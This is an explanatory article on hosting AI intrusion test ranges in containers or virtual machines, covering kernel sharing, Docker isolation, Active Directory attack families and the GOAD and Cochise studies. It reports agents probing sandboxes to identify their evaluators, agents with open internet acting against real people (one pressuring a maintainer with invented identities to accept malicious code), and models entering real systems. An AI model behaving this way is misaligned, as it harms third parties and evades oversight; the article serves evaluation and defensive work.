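# Containers and Virtual Machines as Hosts for AI Intrusion Test Networks

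## Test networks, containers and virtual machines

A cyber range is a network of computers built for others to attack. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency, defines ranges as "interactive, simulated representations of an organization's local network, system, tools, and applications" and lists training and product testing as their uses. AI evaluators also use ranges to test agents, which are models that use tools to act over many steps. They give an agent a command line, tell it to break in, and record how far it gets. They use "range" to mean a purpose-built network of target machines and "trial" to mean one complete run of one agent against one range.

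One or a few servers usually run all the machines in such a range, either as containers, which share the host server's operating system kernel, or as virtual machines (VMs), which each run their own complete operating system. The technology that runs the machines is called the range's substrate.

Before ranges, evaluators mostly used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent connects to a vulnerable server and looks for a hidden string. These are easy to grade because a program only has to compare two strings. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained why the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was moving away from them. Nearly all the challenges ran on Linux servers. At best they were a handful of containers on a flat network, where every machine can reach every other, with few false trails and hardly any monitoring. Breaking into a company involves a lot of exploration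 that competition players would not enjoy, and Ghanem suspected that models would get stuck there.

One of AISI's current ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent has to steal data from a protected internal database in a chain of 32 steps, which evaluators group into nine milestones. AISI reported that a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Such results inform judgements about how dangerous a model is, so it matters what kind of machines the agent was attacking.

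### One trial from start to finish

For *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight ranges entirely out of containers, with 156 target machines in all. To begin a trial, their management software starts the containers of one range, typically about twenty spread over several separate networks, and waits until they respond. It also starts another container as the attacking machine, stocked with tools like those in Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testers. The agent receives the addresses of one or more entry points. At the hardest setting, it receives no information about what lies behind them.

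The agent then works in a loop in which the model proposes a command, the attacking machine runs it, and the output goes back to the model, which proposes the next one. Liu and colleagues allowed the agent 500 steps and two hours.

The agent proves that it has taken over a machine by writing a marker file there. A file in the temporary directory counts as control of an ordinary account. Some tasks require a file in a directory that belongs to root, the Linux administrator account, which only an agent with full rights can write to. A program checks these directories at intervals. Markers that the agent places through Docker, the software that runs the containers, do not count, because that would bypass the network being tested. When the trial ends, the management software clears the state, and the next trial gets a fresh set of targets. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 31.7% of the tasks and averaging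 85 minutes per trial.

A trial on virtual machines follows the same steps. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov et al., 2026) tested ten models on ten challenges, each a single downloadable VM. The test software boots the attacking machine from a clean snapshot, a saved state the machine can return to, and puts it on a private network with the target. The agent types into a text terminal and may search the web through a filter that removes published solutions.

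The researchers split each challenge into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or getting a first command line on the target. To score a trial after it ends, one language model step condenses the log and another decides which checkpoints the agent reached. The best model's average score was 35%. Before the next trial, the software restores the attacking machine's snapshot, which removes command history, temporary files and generated credentials, and resets or reloads the target.

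An agent's score depends on the network being reset before each run. If the agent finds a back door that the previous agent left open, or a service that the previous agent crashed, it is facing a different test. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, ran their agent, Cochise, against GOAD, a public and deliberately vulnerable network of five Windows VMs. The agent did so much damage that they advise rebuilding the whole network after every run. Installing GOAD takes two to three hours and their runs lasted two, so without saved snapshots, an evaluator would spend more time preparing trials than running them.

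### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, divides what intruders do into fifteen tactics. Five stages are enough to follow most ranges, and GPT-5.5's attack on one of the ranges built by Liu and colleagues went through the first four:

- **Reconnaissance** is gathering information about the targets. The agent worked out which services the exposed machines offered and dismissed several of them, among them an empty cache server.
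- A **foothold** is the first machine or account that the attacker controls. The agent exploited a flaw in AJ-Report, a web application for business reports, and could then run commands on that machine as an ordinary user.
- **Privilege escalation** is gaining higher rights on a machine. A database service that was open only to programs on the same machine let the agent become root.
- **Lateral movement** is going from one compromised machine to others. The agent found an administrator's login in that database, built a tunnel into the next network and used the login on a web publishing system there.
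- The **objective** is whatever the attacker came for. In this range it was control of as many machines as possible, and GPT-5.5 fell short because it never found the credentials for the last part of the path.

These stages depend on the operating system to different degrees. A flaw in a web application is much the same wherever the application runs. Privilege escalation is less predictable. In this example the route to root was a badly protected service, but on another machine it might be a bug in the operating system's kernel. Whether a range can offer that second route depends on whether its targets run their own kernels or share the host's.

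### Kernel, user space and system calls

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls the hardware, divides memory among programs and enforces permissions. Everything else, from the command line to the web server, runs in user space, a restricted mode in which a program cannot directly access the disk, the network card or another program's memory. A Linux distribution such as Debian is a kernel plus a large collection of user-space files, and those files will generally run on a kernel from another source.

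A program that needs something from the hardware makes a system call, which Arch Linux's *syscalls(2)* manual page describes as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Programs normally make the call through a small library function that puts the arguments where the kernel reads them. The processor then switches into kernel mode, where "the kernel does the real work", according to the manual published by CS50, Harvard's introductory computing course. Afterwards the processor switches back, and the program continues with a result or an error number.

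To serve a page, a web server makes separate system calls to accept the visitor's connection, open the file that holds the page, read it and send the contents. When the server tries to open the file, the kernel checks whether the server's account may read it. This check still applies to an intruder who has taken over the web server, but one who has taken over the kernel can bypass it because nothing on the machine has more authority than the kernel.

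### One web server on two substrates

Suppose a range needs a Linux server running Nginx, a widely used program for serving web pages. The builder can supply this server as a container or a VM, and the two may look identical from the network.

A container starts from an image, a package of files that does not change once built. The image for a Debian web server would hold a set of basic Debian files, then Nginx, then the pages of the site, stacked in layers that other images can reuse. It has no kernel. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) recommends that an image contain only the executables and libraries that the application needs, and leave all other operating system functions to the host, the machine on which the containers run. For a VM, the builder stores a virtual hard disk, a large file that holds everything a real disk would,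 including a boot loader, a kernel and the usual background services as well as Nginx and the site. People often call this file an image too.

To start an Nginx container, Docker adds a thin writable layer on top of the image and runs Nginx as a process on the host. Docker's *What is a container* gives the start time as about a second, since there is no operating system to boot. A VM needs a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, keeps them apart and gives each one a virtual processor, memory, disk and network card. The VM then boots as a physical machine would. Its kernel loads and starts the background services, including Nginx.

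When Nginx in the container opens a file, the system call goes to the host's kernel, which every container on that host shares. Namespaces and other isolation features in the kernel give each container its own files, processes and network interfaces, but containers with different sets of Linux files still all run on the same kernel version. When Nginx in the VM opens a file, the call goes to the VM's own kernel, which the builder chose and which can be as old or as badly configured as the test requires. That kernel then sends a request to its virtual disk, and the hypervisor handles the request.

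Linux containers need a Linux kernel, so Docker's desktop program for macOS and Windows runs a small Linux VM and puts the containers inside it. Docker notes that cloud providers' servers are also usually VMs that each hold many containers. Saying that a range "runs on virtual machines" can therefore mislead. If one VM contains twenty target containers, the targets still share a kernel, and the range is a container range for the purpose of testing attacks.

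Stopping the container ends the Nginx process, but the container still exists. Docker's *What is a container?* shows the command that lists stopped containers along with running ones. Anything the server or an intruder wrote to disk is in the container's writable layer. Docker's *Storage drivers* explains that deleting the container also deletes this layer but leaves the image unchanged. Microsoft instead says that a container's changes disappear when it stops. For a range on Docker, the safe rule is to delete the container and start a new one from the image.

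An exception is data that builders keep in a volume, a storage area outside the container that Docker recommends for databases. A volume remains after the container is deleted, so an evaluator who deletes only the containers may give the next agent a database that the previous one altered.

By default, a VM's virtual disk keeps the intruder's files, new accounts and changed settings after a shutdown, just as a physical disk would. Removing them takes a deliberate step, normally restoring a snapshot taken before the trial.

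### The machine that attacks and the machines under attack

Descriptions of AI evaluations often mention Docker or a virtual machine without making clear which part of the set-up it hosts. The set-up can have three parts: an agent program that communicates with the model and passes on the model's commands, an attacking machine that executes them, and the targets of the attack.

In Cochise, Happe and Cito supply the agent program as a Docker container. The agent logs in to the attacking machine, a VM running Kali Linux, and runs commands there that reach the five Windows VMs of GOAD. *PentestJudge* (2025), which studies how well language models can judge an agent's conduct during an attack, also targets GOAD but uses a Kali container as the attacking machine. Liu and colleagues use containers for both the attacking machine and the target, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues use VMs for both.

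The targets determine which attacks a range can represent. A login attempt sent from a Linux container to a Windows server still reaches a real Windows server, and giving the attacking machine its own kernel adds nothing to a target that lacks one. Whether the attacking machine is a container or a VM does matter for confining the agent, and some attack tools need kernel functions that a container may not have, but neither changes what there is to attack. "Container range" and "VM range" are therefore best understood as descriptions of the targets, and the *PentestJudge* set-up counts as a VM range even though it includes a Docker container.

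Evaluators have made different choices between containers and VMs. Al-Kaswan and colleagues preferred VMs because they isolate the agent more strongly, many existing challenges come as VM images, and some attacks work on the kernel itself. Ghanem said that AISI had considered adding firewall-like tools to a container network but decided against it because it would still have been difficult to host systems other than Linux and monitor the network realistically. Liu and colleagues wanted an open benchmark that others could deploy and repeat, and they ran it on a single Linux server. They list attacks on Windows domains, the centrally managed networks common in companies, among the things they did not test. VMs can also take up a lot of memory and disk space. The five Windows targets that Happe and Cito used took up 20 gigabytes of memory and 103 gigabytes of disk.

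Choosing between containers and virtual machines requires knowing which attacks each can represent and how much time, memory and money each uses over the many trials needed for a reliable score. The answers also affect how to interpret published results. If an agent compromises a third of a container range, the result may be good evidence of its skill with web applications and stolen passwords but very weak evidence of its skill with Windows domains or kernel bugs, which it had no chance to attack.

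## What a shared kernel does to a target host

When Docker starts a container on Linux, it starts an ordinary process and restricts it using several separate kernel features. Namespaces give the process its own files, network and process list. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time it can use. Capabilities limit the powers of its root account, and a filter called seccomp blocks some system calls. An intruder on a containerised target can notice the effects of all of these features, but the target still shares the host's kernel.

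### Namespaces and control groups

A namespace takes a resource that normally exists once per machine and gives a group of processes what appears to be their own copy. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types:

| Namespace | What a container can have to itself |
|---|---|
| Mount | The file systems it can reach |
| PID | Process numbers |
| Network | Network devices, addresses and ports |
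| UTS | Hostname and domain name |
| IPC | Message queues and similar channels between programs |
| Cgroup | Its own root in the tree of control groups |
| User | User and group numbers |
| Time | Clocks that measure elapsed time |

Each container has its own network namespace, so twenty containers on one server can each run a website on port 80. Docker compares the containers on a host to physical machines plugged into the same Ethernet switch. An agent that scans them from outside has little reason to suspect that they aren't separate machines, and the differences mostly appear once it has a command line on a target.

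Docker leaves user namespaces off by default, so root in the container has the same user ID as root on the host. Only the container's other restrictions make its root less powerful than the host's.

All containers on a host still share some things. The time namespace does not cover the date and time of day, according to Docker's seccomp documentation. To make one target's clock show 2019, perhaps so that an old certificate is still valid, a designer has to change the clock for the whole host or give individual programs a false date. The kernel keyring, which stores passwords and encryption keys, also has no namespace. Kernel modules, the drivers and other kernel code that an administrator can add while the machine is running, have none either.

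Control groups stop one container from using up the memory, processor time or disk bandwidth that the others need, but they do not keep it out of the others' data. An agent in a range may try thousands of passwords against a login page and overload the server behind it. If the designer has set limits, the neighbouring targets should still respond.

### Capabilities and seccomp

Linux traditionally let processes running as root do almost anything and restricted all others. Capabilities split root's authority into about forty permissions that the kernel can grant separately. A web server, for instance, may need permission to use a port below 1024 but no other root power.

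Docker grants a container 14 capabilities by default, which the monitoring company Datadog lists in *Kernel capabilities in Linux should only be granted when necessary*. Among other things, they let root in the container override file permissions, change who owns a file, switch to another account and send hand-built network packets. An intruder who becomes root can therefore read every password file in the container, as on a real server. The defaults are less strict than Docker's security guide might suggest. They permit raw network access, new device files and changes of file ownership, all of which the guide gives as examples of what a container can do without.

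The list leaves out the capabilities for loading kernel modules, mounting file systems, setting the clock and restarting the machine. An agent that becomes root and tries any of these gets an error, whereas root on a real server would succeed.

Seccomp filters individual system calls. Docker's default profile allows a listed set of calls and blocks the rest, about 44 out of more than 300. Many of the blocked calls, such as those for mounting and module loading, also require a capability that the container lacks. Others are blocked because they give access to resources that namespaces don't isolate, such as the shared keyring. Docker blocks io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, because bugs in it have allowed attackers to break out of containers.

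The filter also stops a container from creating new namespaces, so by default a target cannot run containers of its own. Many companies run Docker on their servers, and a range that includes such a server needs looser settings or a VM.

A call refused under these defaults usually produces a "permission denied" message. An evaluator who does not know the defaults could see that message in a trial's logs and conclude that the model made an error, when the container had blocked a sound command.

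### What an intruder finds on the target

An agent that has exploited a flaw in a web application and can run commands on the server would naturally check the kernel version next. In a container that shares its host's kernel, this gives the agent the host's kernel version. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compared five products that run AI-written code in isolation. Daytona, the one that shared its host's kernel, revealed the host's kernel version, its disk's model and serial number, and its processor's microcode revision, which helps to show which hardware flaws the host has patched. The three products built on microVMs (stripped-down virtual machines) each reported their own kernel. gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host, reported a made-up version number.

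In a range, a shared kernel can mean that a target with the files of a 2019 Debian release reports a kernel that another distribution built in 2026. A human tester would immediately recognise such a target as a container, and a capable model probably would too.

A container also runs few processes. Docker notes that a typical server runs several programs as root, including SSH for remote logins, cron for scheduled jobs, and services for logging and network configuration. With containers, the host or other infrastructure handles almost all of this work. Docker's *Run multiple processes in a container* recommends one service per container. It also advises against running a full init system, which starts and supervises all other programs on a normal Linux machine, and offers a tiny replacement that cleans up finished processes.

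An agent that lists the processes on a containerised web server may find only the web server and its own shell. There may be no SSH service on which to try a stolen password, no scheduled job to tamper with, and no system log of who logged in and from where. Docker usually collects the server's output on the host, out of the agent's reach. The container also has no disks or other hardware to manage, so it runs none of the usual device services.

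This sparseness can bias a score in either direction. It removes routes that an attacker could use on a real server, but it also makes whatever the designer planted easier to find. A file of database passwords stands out on a machine that contains little else. On an ordinary server, the agent would have to find it among years of logs, backups and half-configured services, and Ghanem suspected that models would get stuck in this kind of exploration.

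On Linux systems that use systemd, a common init system, an agent can check directly for a container by running a command that detects virtualization. Arch Linux's *systemd-detect-virt(1)* manual page lists Docker and Podman among the container systems that the command recognises. The command also recognises most hypervisors, so an agent can often detect a VM the same way. Neither result proves that the agent is in a test, since companies run real services in containers and VMs.

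Other details can be more revealing. For *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted programs) and told it to find out as much as it could about where it was. The agent identified AISI by name from network settings and security certificates. It used a username in the container's DNS settings to find an employee's full name, and it identified the cloud provider from hardware identifiers and version strings. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

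The agent had instructions to investigate, so the experiment does not show how often agents do this unprompted. Most of the clues were unrelated to the kernel and could have appeared in a VM. AISI warns against stripping everything out, because an empty environment can also suggest a test. That is a drawback of the bare containers that Docker's advice produces, at least when evaluators want the agent to behave as it would on a real network.

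### What a designer can change

A container is empty mostly by convention, and a designer can fill it. Docker describes how to run several services in one container with a start-up script or with supervisord, a program that starts and monitors other programs. A designer can use either to add SSH, scheduled jobs and a logging service, and then fill the disk with plausible files. The result is still a container, though it takes more work to build and uses more memory.

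Restoring the blocked functions is riskier. Docker lets an operator add capabilities to a container, replace its seccomp profile or turn the filter off. Each change makes the target behave more like a real server but also gives the agent more access to the kernel that runs the whole range.

| Difference from a real server | Can a designer remove it? |
|---|---|
| Few processes, no scheduled jobs or system logs | Yes, by adding services to the image |
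| No init system | Yes, though a full one may need looser settings |
| Refused mounts and other blocked calls | Partly, at the cost of weaker protection for the host |
| Host's hardware details | Partly, by hiding the files that contain them |
| Date and time | Only for the whole host, or program by program |
| Kernel version, patches and modules | No |

A designer could also make a target report a false kernel version, but this would probably do more harm than good. The agent might spend much of its trial trying to exploit a flaw that is present only in the reported version, and its failure would not measure its skill.

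### One kernel version for every target

An older image contains older programs and libraries but does not change the kernel. When an administrator patches the host's kernel, the patch applies to every container on that host at once.

Copy Fail, a flaw made public on 29 April 2026, lets an ordinary user become root on unpatched Linux kernels from version 4.17 onwards, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). A designer who wants a network of five servers, with all but one patched against this flaw, can build it from VMs by running an unpatched kernel on one of them. Containers on a single host share its kernel, so either all five targets have the flaw or none of them do.

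If the host's kernel is unpatched, the agent may be able to exploit the same kernel flaw on every target, including those the designer meant to be difficult. Patching the kernel removes the flaw even from the server that is supposed to be neglected.

Seccomp can partly solve this problem. Docker has added a rule to its default seccomp profile that stops programs in a container from reaching the flawed part of the kernel. On an unpatched host, a designer could remove the rule for one container and keep it for the rest. But all five containers would still report the same kernel version, and the exposed one would endanger the host. This method would also work only for flaws that a filter can block. Two VMs with different kernels, each running some of the containers, would provide a real mixture of kernels.

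The shared kernel also makes container ranges harder to reproduce. If two teams run identical images on servers with different kernels, one team's agents may have a route to root that the other's lack. Docker's default settings also change over time. A published score is easier to interpret if the evaluators state the host's kernel version, the Docker version and any changes to the default settings.

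### Risk to the host

A kernel flaw that an agent triggers in one container affects the kernel that every other container uses. The CERT Coordination Center warns that attackers may be able to use one such flaw, Copy Fail, to escape a container. The kernel inside a VM is just as vulnerable, and an intruder can become root there too, but the flaw gives no direct way past the hypervisor, so the damage stays within that VM.

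In an evaluation, the host may run several trials at once, along with the program that scores them, and store the logs that evaluators will later read. An agent that controlled the host's kernel could change all of these. For example, it could place the marker files that count as proof of success on targets it had never attacked. Even a failed attack can do damage, because attacks on kernels often crash them. A crash of the shared kernel stops every container on the host, whereas a crash of a VM's own kernel stops only that VM.

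Designers of container ranges therefore have to choose between a secure host and a kernel with flaws for the agent to attack, a choice that VM ranges mostly avoid. The safest host for containers has a fully patched kernel and strict filters, which leave an agent almost no kernel flaws to attack. A VM can run a badly outdated kernel on a fully patched host. Hypervisors also have flaws, so a VM does not fully protect the host, but an agent would have to find and exploit a hypervisor flaw in addition to any flaw in the VM's kernel.

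Docker acknowledges that a container's default settings may isolate it incompletely, especially in combination with kernel flaws. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that runs each AI coding agent in a microVM with its own kernel. Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2025), in *LLMs as Hackers*, recommend virtual machines for attack experiments because the commands are unpredictable and may be destructive. They add that the virtual network should not be reachable from the public internet.

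### The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit

AISI has turned these concerns into a procedure for choosing a sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a set of tools that AISI released in August 2025 for Inspect, its open-source framework for evaluating AI models. Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model asks to run, so the program that communicates with the model does not share an environment with the agent's commands.

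The accompanying protocol classifies isolation along three axes:

- **Tooling** covers what the model can do at all, such as whether it can execute code or only use a few fixed tools.
- **Host** covers how well the sandbox prevents the model from escaping to the machine that runs it, or damaging that machine.
- **Network** covers which outside systems the model can reach, including the internet.

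An evaluation can restrict an agent tightly in some ways and loosely in others. An agent in a cyber range needs a command line and many attack tools, so evaluators cannot restrict its tools much without spoiling the test. They have to rely on host and network restrictions for protection instead.

The toolkit came with three plugins. One uses Docker Compose, which starts several containers from one configuration file, and AISI presents it as the easy way to begin. Another uses Kubernetes, which manages containers across many servers, for more complex environments and for starting and stopping containers as demand changes. The third uses Proxmox, a platform for running virtual machines, and AISI intends it for high-risk evaluations. *Inspect Extensions* now also lists plugins for VMs on Amazon's EC2 cloud service and for Vagrant, a tool that works with several hypervisors.

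AISI said in 2025 that its main concern was agents damaging infrastructure by accident, but it was also testing whether agents could escape. In March 2026 it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures how well agents can escape from containers.

### Outbound network access

A hypervisor separates a VM from the host's kernel and memory, but it does not control where the VM may send network traffic. If the virtual network has a route to the internet, an agent in a VM can use it just as an agent in a container can.

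In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 runs in all, with the agents in VMs. It deliberately left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

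In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, and none of the agents had tried to break out of the sandbox. The VMs had kept the agents isolated from the host, but the network was open.

AISI's security team noticed the problem when general monitoring detected data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor, and it stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI is now building finer network controls into its ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during a trial. It will also require evaluators to justify internet access each time, instead of granting it by default.

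Internet access can also be left open by mistake. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems, which Anthropic attributed to a misconfigured test environment supplied by a third party. Anthropic found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which the models might have had internet access. The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic later identified a fourth incident, from January 2026. Evaluators can catch this kind of error with less effort before a trial by trying to reach an outside address from the attacking machine and from every target. The targets need checking because an agent that takes one over can use its connection.

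## Windows hosts and Active Directory domains

Containers can imitate many Linux servers, but most large companies run their internal networks on Windows. They manage employees' accounts, computers and permissions with Active Directory (AD), a Microsoft system that groups these into domains. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the thousand largest US companies use AD to manage identities.

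Intruders go after a company's domain because whoever controls it can log in as any employee and change the settings of any computer in it. Ransomware gangs use this control to install their program across a whole network at once. A range without a domain leaves out the stage of an intrusion in which an intruder can use one stolen password to gain control of the company's entire network.

### How a Windows domain works

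A home computer usually checks its user's password itself. A computer that has joined a domain relies on a domain controller to check it. The domain controller is a Windows server that holds the accounts for the whole organisation, so an employee can log in to any joined computer with the same password. Each joined computer also has its own account and password, which it uses to prove to the domain controller that it belongs to the domain.

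The domain controller keeps these accounts in a database called the directory. Every user, computer and group has an entry there, with a list of who may read or change it. For instance, a help desk might be allowed to reset the passwords of ordinary staff but not those of administrators.

Most logins in a domain use Kerberos, a protocol in which computers present encrypted tickets instead of passwords. Opening a document on a file server takes three exchanges:

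1. The employee's computer encrypts the current time with a key derived from the password and sends the result to the domain controller, which has the same key and can check it. The domain controller replies with a ticket-granting ticket, which serves as proof that the employee has logged in.
2. The computer sends this ticket back and asks for access to the file server. The domain controller issues a service ticket and encrypts it with a key that belongs to the file server's account.
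3. The computer presents the service ticket to the file server, which decrypts it, reads the employee's name and groups, and decides whether to open the document.

Only the first exchange needs the password. The tickets stay valid for hours, and an attacker who copies them can use them from another machine. In the second exchange, the domain controller does not check whether the employee has any reason to use the server, so any account in the domain can request a ticket for almost any service. Attackers exploit this.

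Many networks also still accept NTLM, an older login protocol. The server sends a random number, and the client computes a reply from that number and a hash (a scrambled form) of the password. An attacker who has stolen the hash can therefore log in without the password. An attacker between two machines can also log in as the victim by relaying the random number and the reply, without learning the password or the hash.

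Windows keeps the hashes and tickets of logged-in users in the memory of a process called LSASS so that they don't have to retype their passwords. An intruder who becomes administrator of one machine can often read these credentials. If a domain administrator is logged in there, the intruder may gain control of the whole domain.

Administrators use group policy to configure many computers together. They write a policy once, the domain controllers publish it, and the computers it covers regularly fetch and apply it. A policy can run scripts or install software, so anyone who can edit a policy controls all the computers it covers.

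Programs such as databases log in with service accounts. Nobody routinely types the passwords for these accounts, so a weak password may stay unchanged for years. Many companies also run Active Directory Certificate Services, which issues digital certificates that can replace a password at login. Templates determine who may request which certificate, and a misconfigured template may let an ordinary employee request one in an administrator's name.

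Large organisations often have several domains. A trust between two domains lets users from one log in to servers in the other. Domains with a common configuration form a forest, in which trusts exist automatically. Administrators can also add trusts between forests.

Attackers combine these mechanisms. Dos Santos estimates that getting from first access to control of a forest typically takes three to seven techniques in sequence, each of which yields the password, permission or ticket that the next one requires. An agent has to keep track of a growing collection of credentials and where each one works.

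### Why containers cannot supply a domain

Windows containers need a Windows kernel, so they cannot run on a Linux host such as the server that Liu and colleagues used. Microsoft's *Support policy for Windows Server containers in on-premises scenarios* lists only Windows systems as hosts.

A designer could move the range to a Windows server, where containers can share the host's kernel as they do on Linux, although some newer images will not run on older hosts. Microsoft also offers Hyper-V isolation, which puts each container in a small VM with its own kernel. If the Windows host is already a VM, Hyper-V isolation requires nested virtualization (running VMs inside another VM).

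Hyper-V isolation gives each container its own kernel, but Microsoft states that containers still cannot join a domain. A container therefore has no computer account in the directory and receives no group policy. It also cannot simulate an office PC where employees log in with domain accounts and leave credentials behind.

A Windows container also cannot serve as the domain controller, because a domain controller must belong to the domain it runs and a container cannot join one. This applies even to containers built from Microsoft's Windows Server Core image, which includes most Windows server roles.

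Microsoft does let programs in containers use a domain, through a group managed service account (gMSA) whose password the domain generates and changes automatically. An administrator can assign a gMSA to a container, and services inside the container then use it to identify themselves to other servers. An agent that took over a containerised website could also use the account, perhaps to reach a company database.

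A gMSA gives the agent a domain identity to abuse, which has some value in a test, but it does not make the container a domain member. No employees log in to the container, so its memory holds none of their credentials, and the domain controller that authenticates the account must still run elsewhere. Some projects package Windows for Docker by running an entire VM inside a container, in which case the agent is attacking a VM.

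### Attacks that need a domain

A range without a domain loses five families of attack:

- **Ticket and hash abuse.** In Kerberoasting, an attacker with any domain account requests service tickets and tries to guess the service accounts' passwords from them. The guessing happens on the attacker's own machine, where no lockout applies. AS-REP roasting does the same to accounts for which an administrator has switched off the password check in the first Kerberos exchange. Attackers also reuse stolen tickets and hashes directly, or relay NTLM logins as they happen.
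- **Credential theft from Windows memory.** An intruder with administrator rights on one machine reads other people's hashes and tickets out of LSASS and uses them on the next machine.
- **Directory permission abuse.** An account may have the right to reset another account's password or change a group's membership. Several such rights in a row can lead from a junior employee to a domain administrator. DCSync, a related technique, misuses the right to copy the directory, which domain controllers need to stay synchronised, to obtain the domain's password hashes.
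- **Certificate abuse.** The attacker uses a flawed template to obtain a certificate in someone else's name and logs in with it.
- **Movement between trusted domains.** Control of one domain becomes a route into another, through the trust itself or through servers connected across it.

Container ranges can still test many other parts of a corporate intrusion, such as those in GPT-5.5's attack described earlier, but an agent there cannot exploit the central system that connects employees, computers and permissions.

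### Samba and machines labelled "AD"

The closest substitute is Samba, an open-source program that provides Windows file sharing and logins on other systems. It runs in a Linux container and can act as a domain controller, with its own directory, Kerberos service and group policy files. Other Linux containers can join its domain as file servers or workstations.

The set-up may need more privileges than Docker grants by default. Samba normally stores Windows file permissions in file attributes that only a highly privileged process can write. A designer can grant the container that privilege, at some risk to the host, or have Samba keep the permissions in a database file instead.

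| Attack family | What a Samba domain in containers offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket and hash abuse | Working Kerberos and NTLM, so an agent can guess passwords from tickets and reuse stolen hashes | Windows services that an attacker can trick into logging in elsewhere |
| Credential theft from Windows memory | Files on Linux machines that hold tickets and keys | LSASS and the protections around it |
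| Directory permission abuse | Directory entries with Windows-style permissions | Windows computers that would carry out an altered group policy |
| Certificate abuse | No equivalent | Certificate Services and its templates |
| Movement between trusted domains | Trusts between separate domains | Complete support for forests of several domains |

Samba's code also differs from Microsoft's, so it lacks the bugs in the Windows print service, for example, and has others of its own. An agent may recognise Samba from the server's replies and sensibly skip every technique that needs Windows. Taking over a Samba domain is fair evidence that an agent understands Kerberos and directory permissions, but much weaker evidence that it could take over a Windows domain, where the route often depends on who has logged in to which machine.

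Alias Robotics' *Cyber Range Benchmarks* describes twelve ranges that run in Docker containers. Its diagram of a typical range shows a corporate network with a box marked "AD" alongside a web server, a database and a backup server. The description does not specify what software the "AD" box represents, and only paying subscribers can run the ranges.

If such a machine runs in a Linux container, it cannot be running Microsoft's Active Directory. It could be running Samba. It could also be running a plain directory server, which stores users and groups but issues no Kerberos tickets, or a web application that imitates a company login. Readers need to know which of the five families the agent could have used before they treat a score from such a range as evidence about Windows networks.

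### What GOAD contains

The Game of Active Directory (GOAD), maintained by the security company Orange Cyberdefense, supplies all five families because its five machines are Windows VMs. Three are domain controllers, one for each of its three domains. The other two are member servers that run websites and Microsoft SQL Server, a database program.

The network also has simulated users, whose scheduled activity produces logins about every five minutes. An attacker who listens long enough can capture or relay these logins. Happe's netidee blog post *How We Got Here?* (2026) compares GOAD to the network of a typical small or medium-sized company and notes that GOAD includes Microsoft Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus program.

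GOAD's builders planted many weaknesses. Dos Santos lists reused passwords, service accounts open to Kerberoasting, excessive directory permissions, linked SQL servers, two well-known certificate flaws and a trust between forests with some of its protections switched off. Others are in ordinary files. A script in a shared folder contains an employee's password, and another file is a message from one character to another that hints at a password.

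Several of these weaknesses can lead to the same account, and the builders keep adding more. Happe and Cito concluded that GOAD's published attack diagrams are too incomplete to serve as a full list of routes. This makes a percentage score hard to define. Evaluators instead count the accounts or domains that the agent takes over, or write their own list of techniques and check how many the agent finds.

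GOAD also varies between teams. Microsoft's free evaluation licences for Windows last 180 days, so GOAD's maintainers cannot distribute finished VMs and each team builds its own. Happe and Cito used version 3, published the exact revision, and ran both Windows Server 2016 and 2019. They had to leave out one database tool because Microsoft no longer offered it for download. Dos Santos used version 2 with Server 2019 throughout. Happe and Cito describe one forest, while dos Santos describes two.

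### The Cochise study

Happe and Cito's 2025 study was the first in which a fully autonomous language model agent compromised accounts in GOAD. They designed it as an assumed breach, a security test that assumes an attacker is already inside the internal network. Their agent, Cochise, began with full control of its Kali VM and a list of possible usernames, but no passwords.

Cochise divides the work between a planner and an executor. The planner keeps a tree of tasks, chooses the next one and hands it to the executor. The executor runs commands on the Kali VM for up to ten rounds, reports back and loses its memory of the task. The planner then updates the tree. This keeps the history short, but anything the planner doesn't record is lost.

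The rules resembled those of a professional security test. The agent could guess passwords offline using a large public word list. It could also try a few guesses of its own against live accounts, as long as it avoided locking them. Its instructions were to seek control of the domain and take over as many accounts as possible on the way.

Happe and Cito tested five configurations:

| Configuration | Reason for including it |
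|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 as planner with GPT-4o as executor | A reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, paired with a cheaper model |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | A single model with built-in reasoning |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | A closed model without reasoning |
| DeepSeek-V3 | An open-weight model without reasoning |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 | A small open-weight reasoning model that a company could run on its own hardware |

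Happe and Cito ran each configuration six times, for two hours each time. They chose the number of runs by repeating them until two in a row produced no new accounts or leads. The slowest configuration to reach this point needed six runs, so they gave the others six as well.

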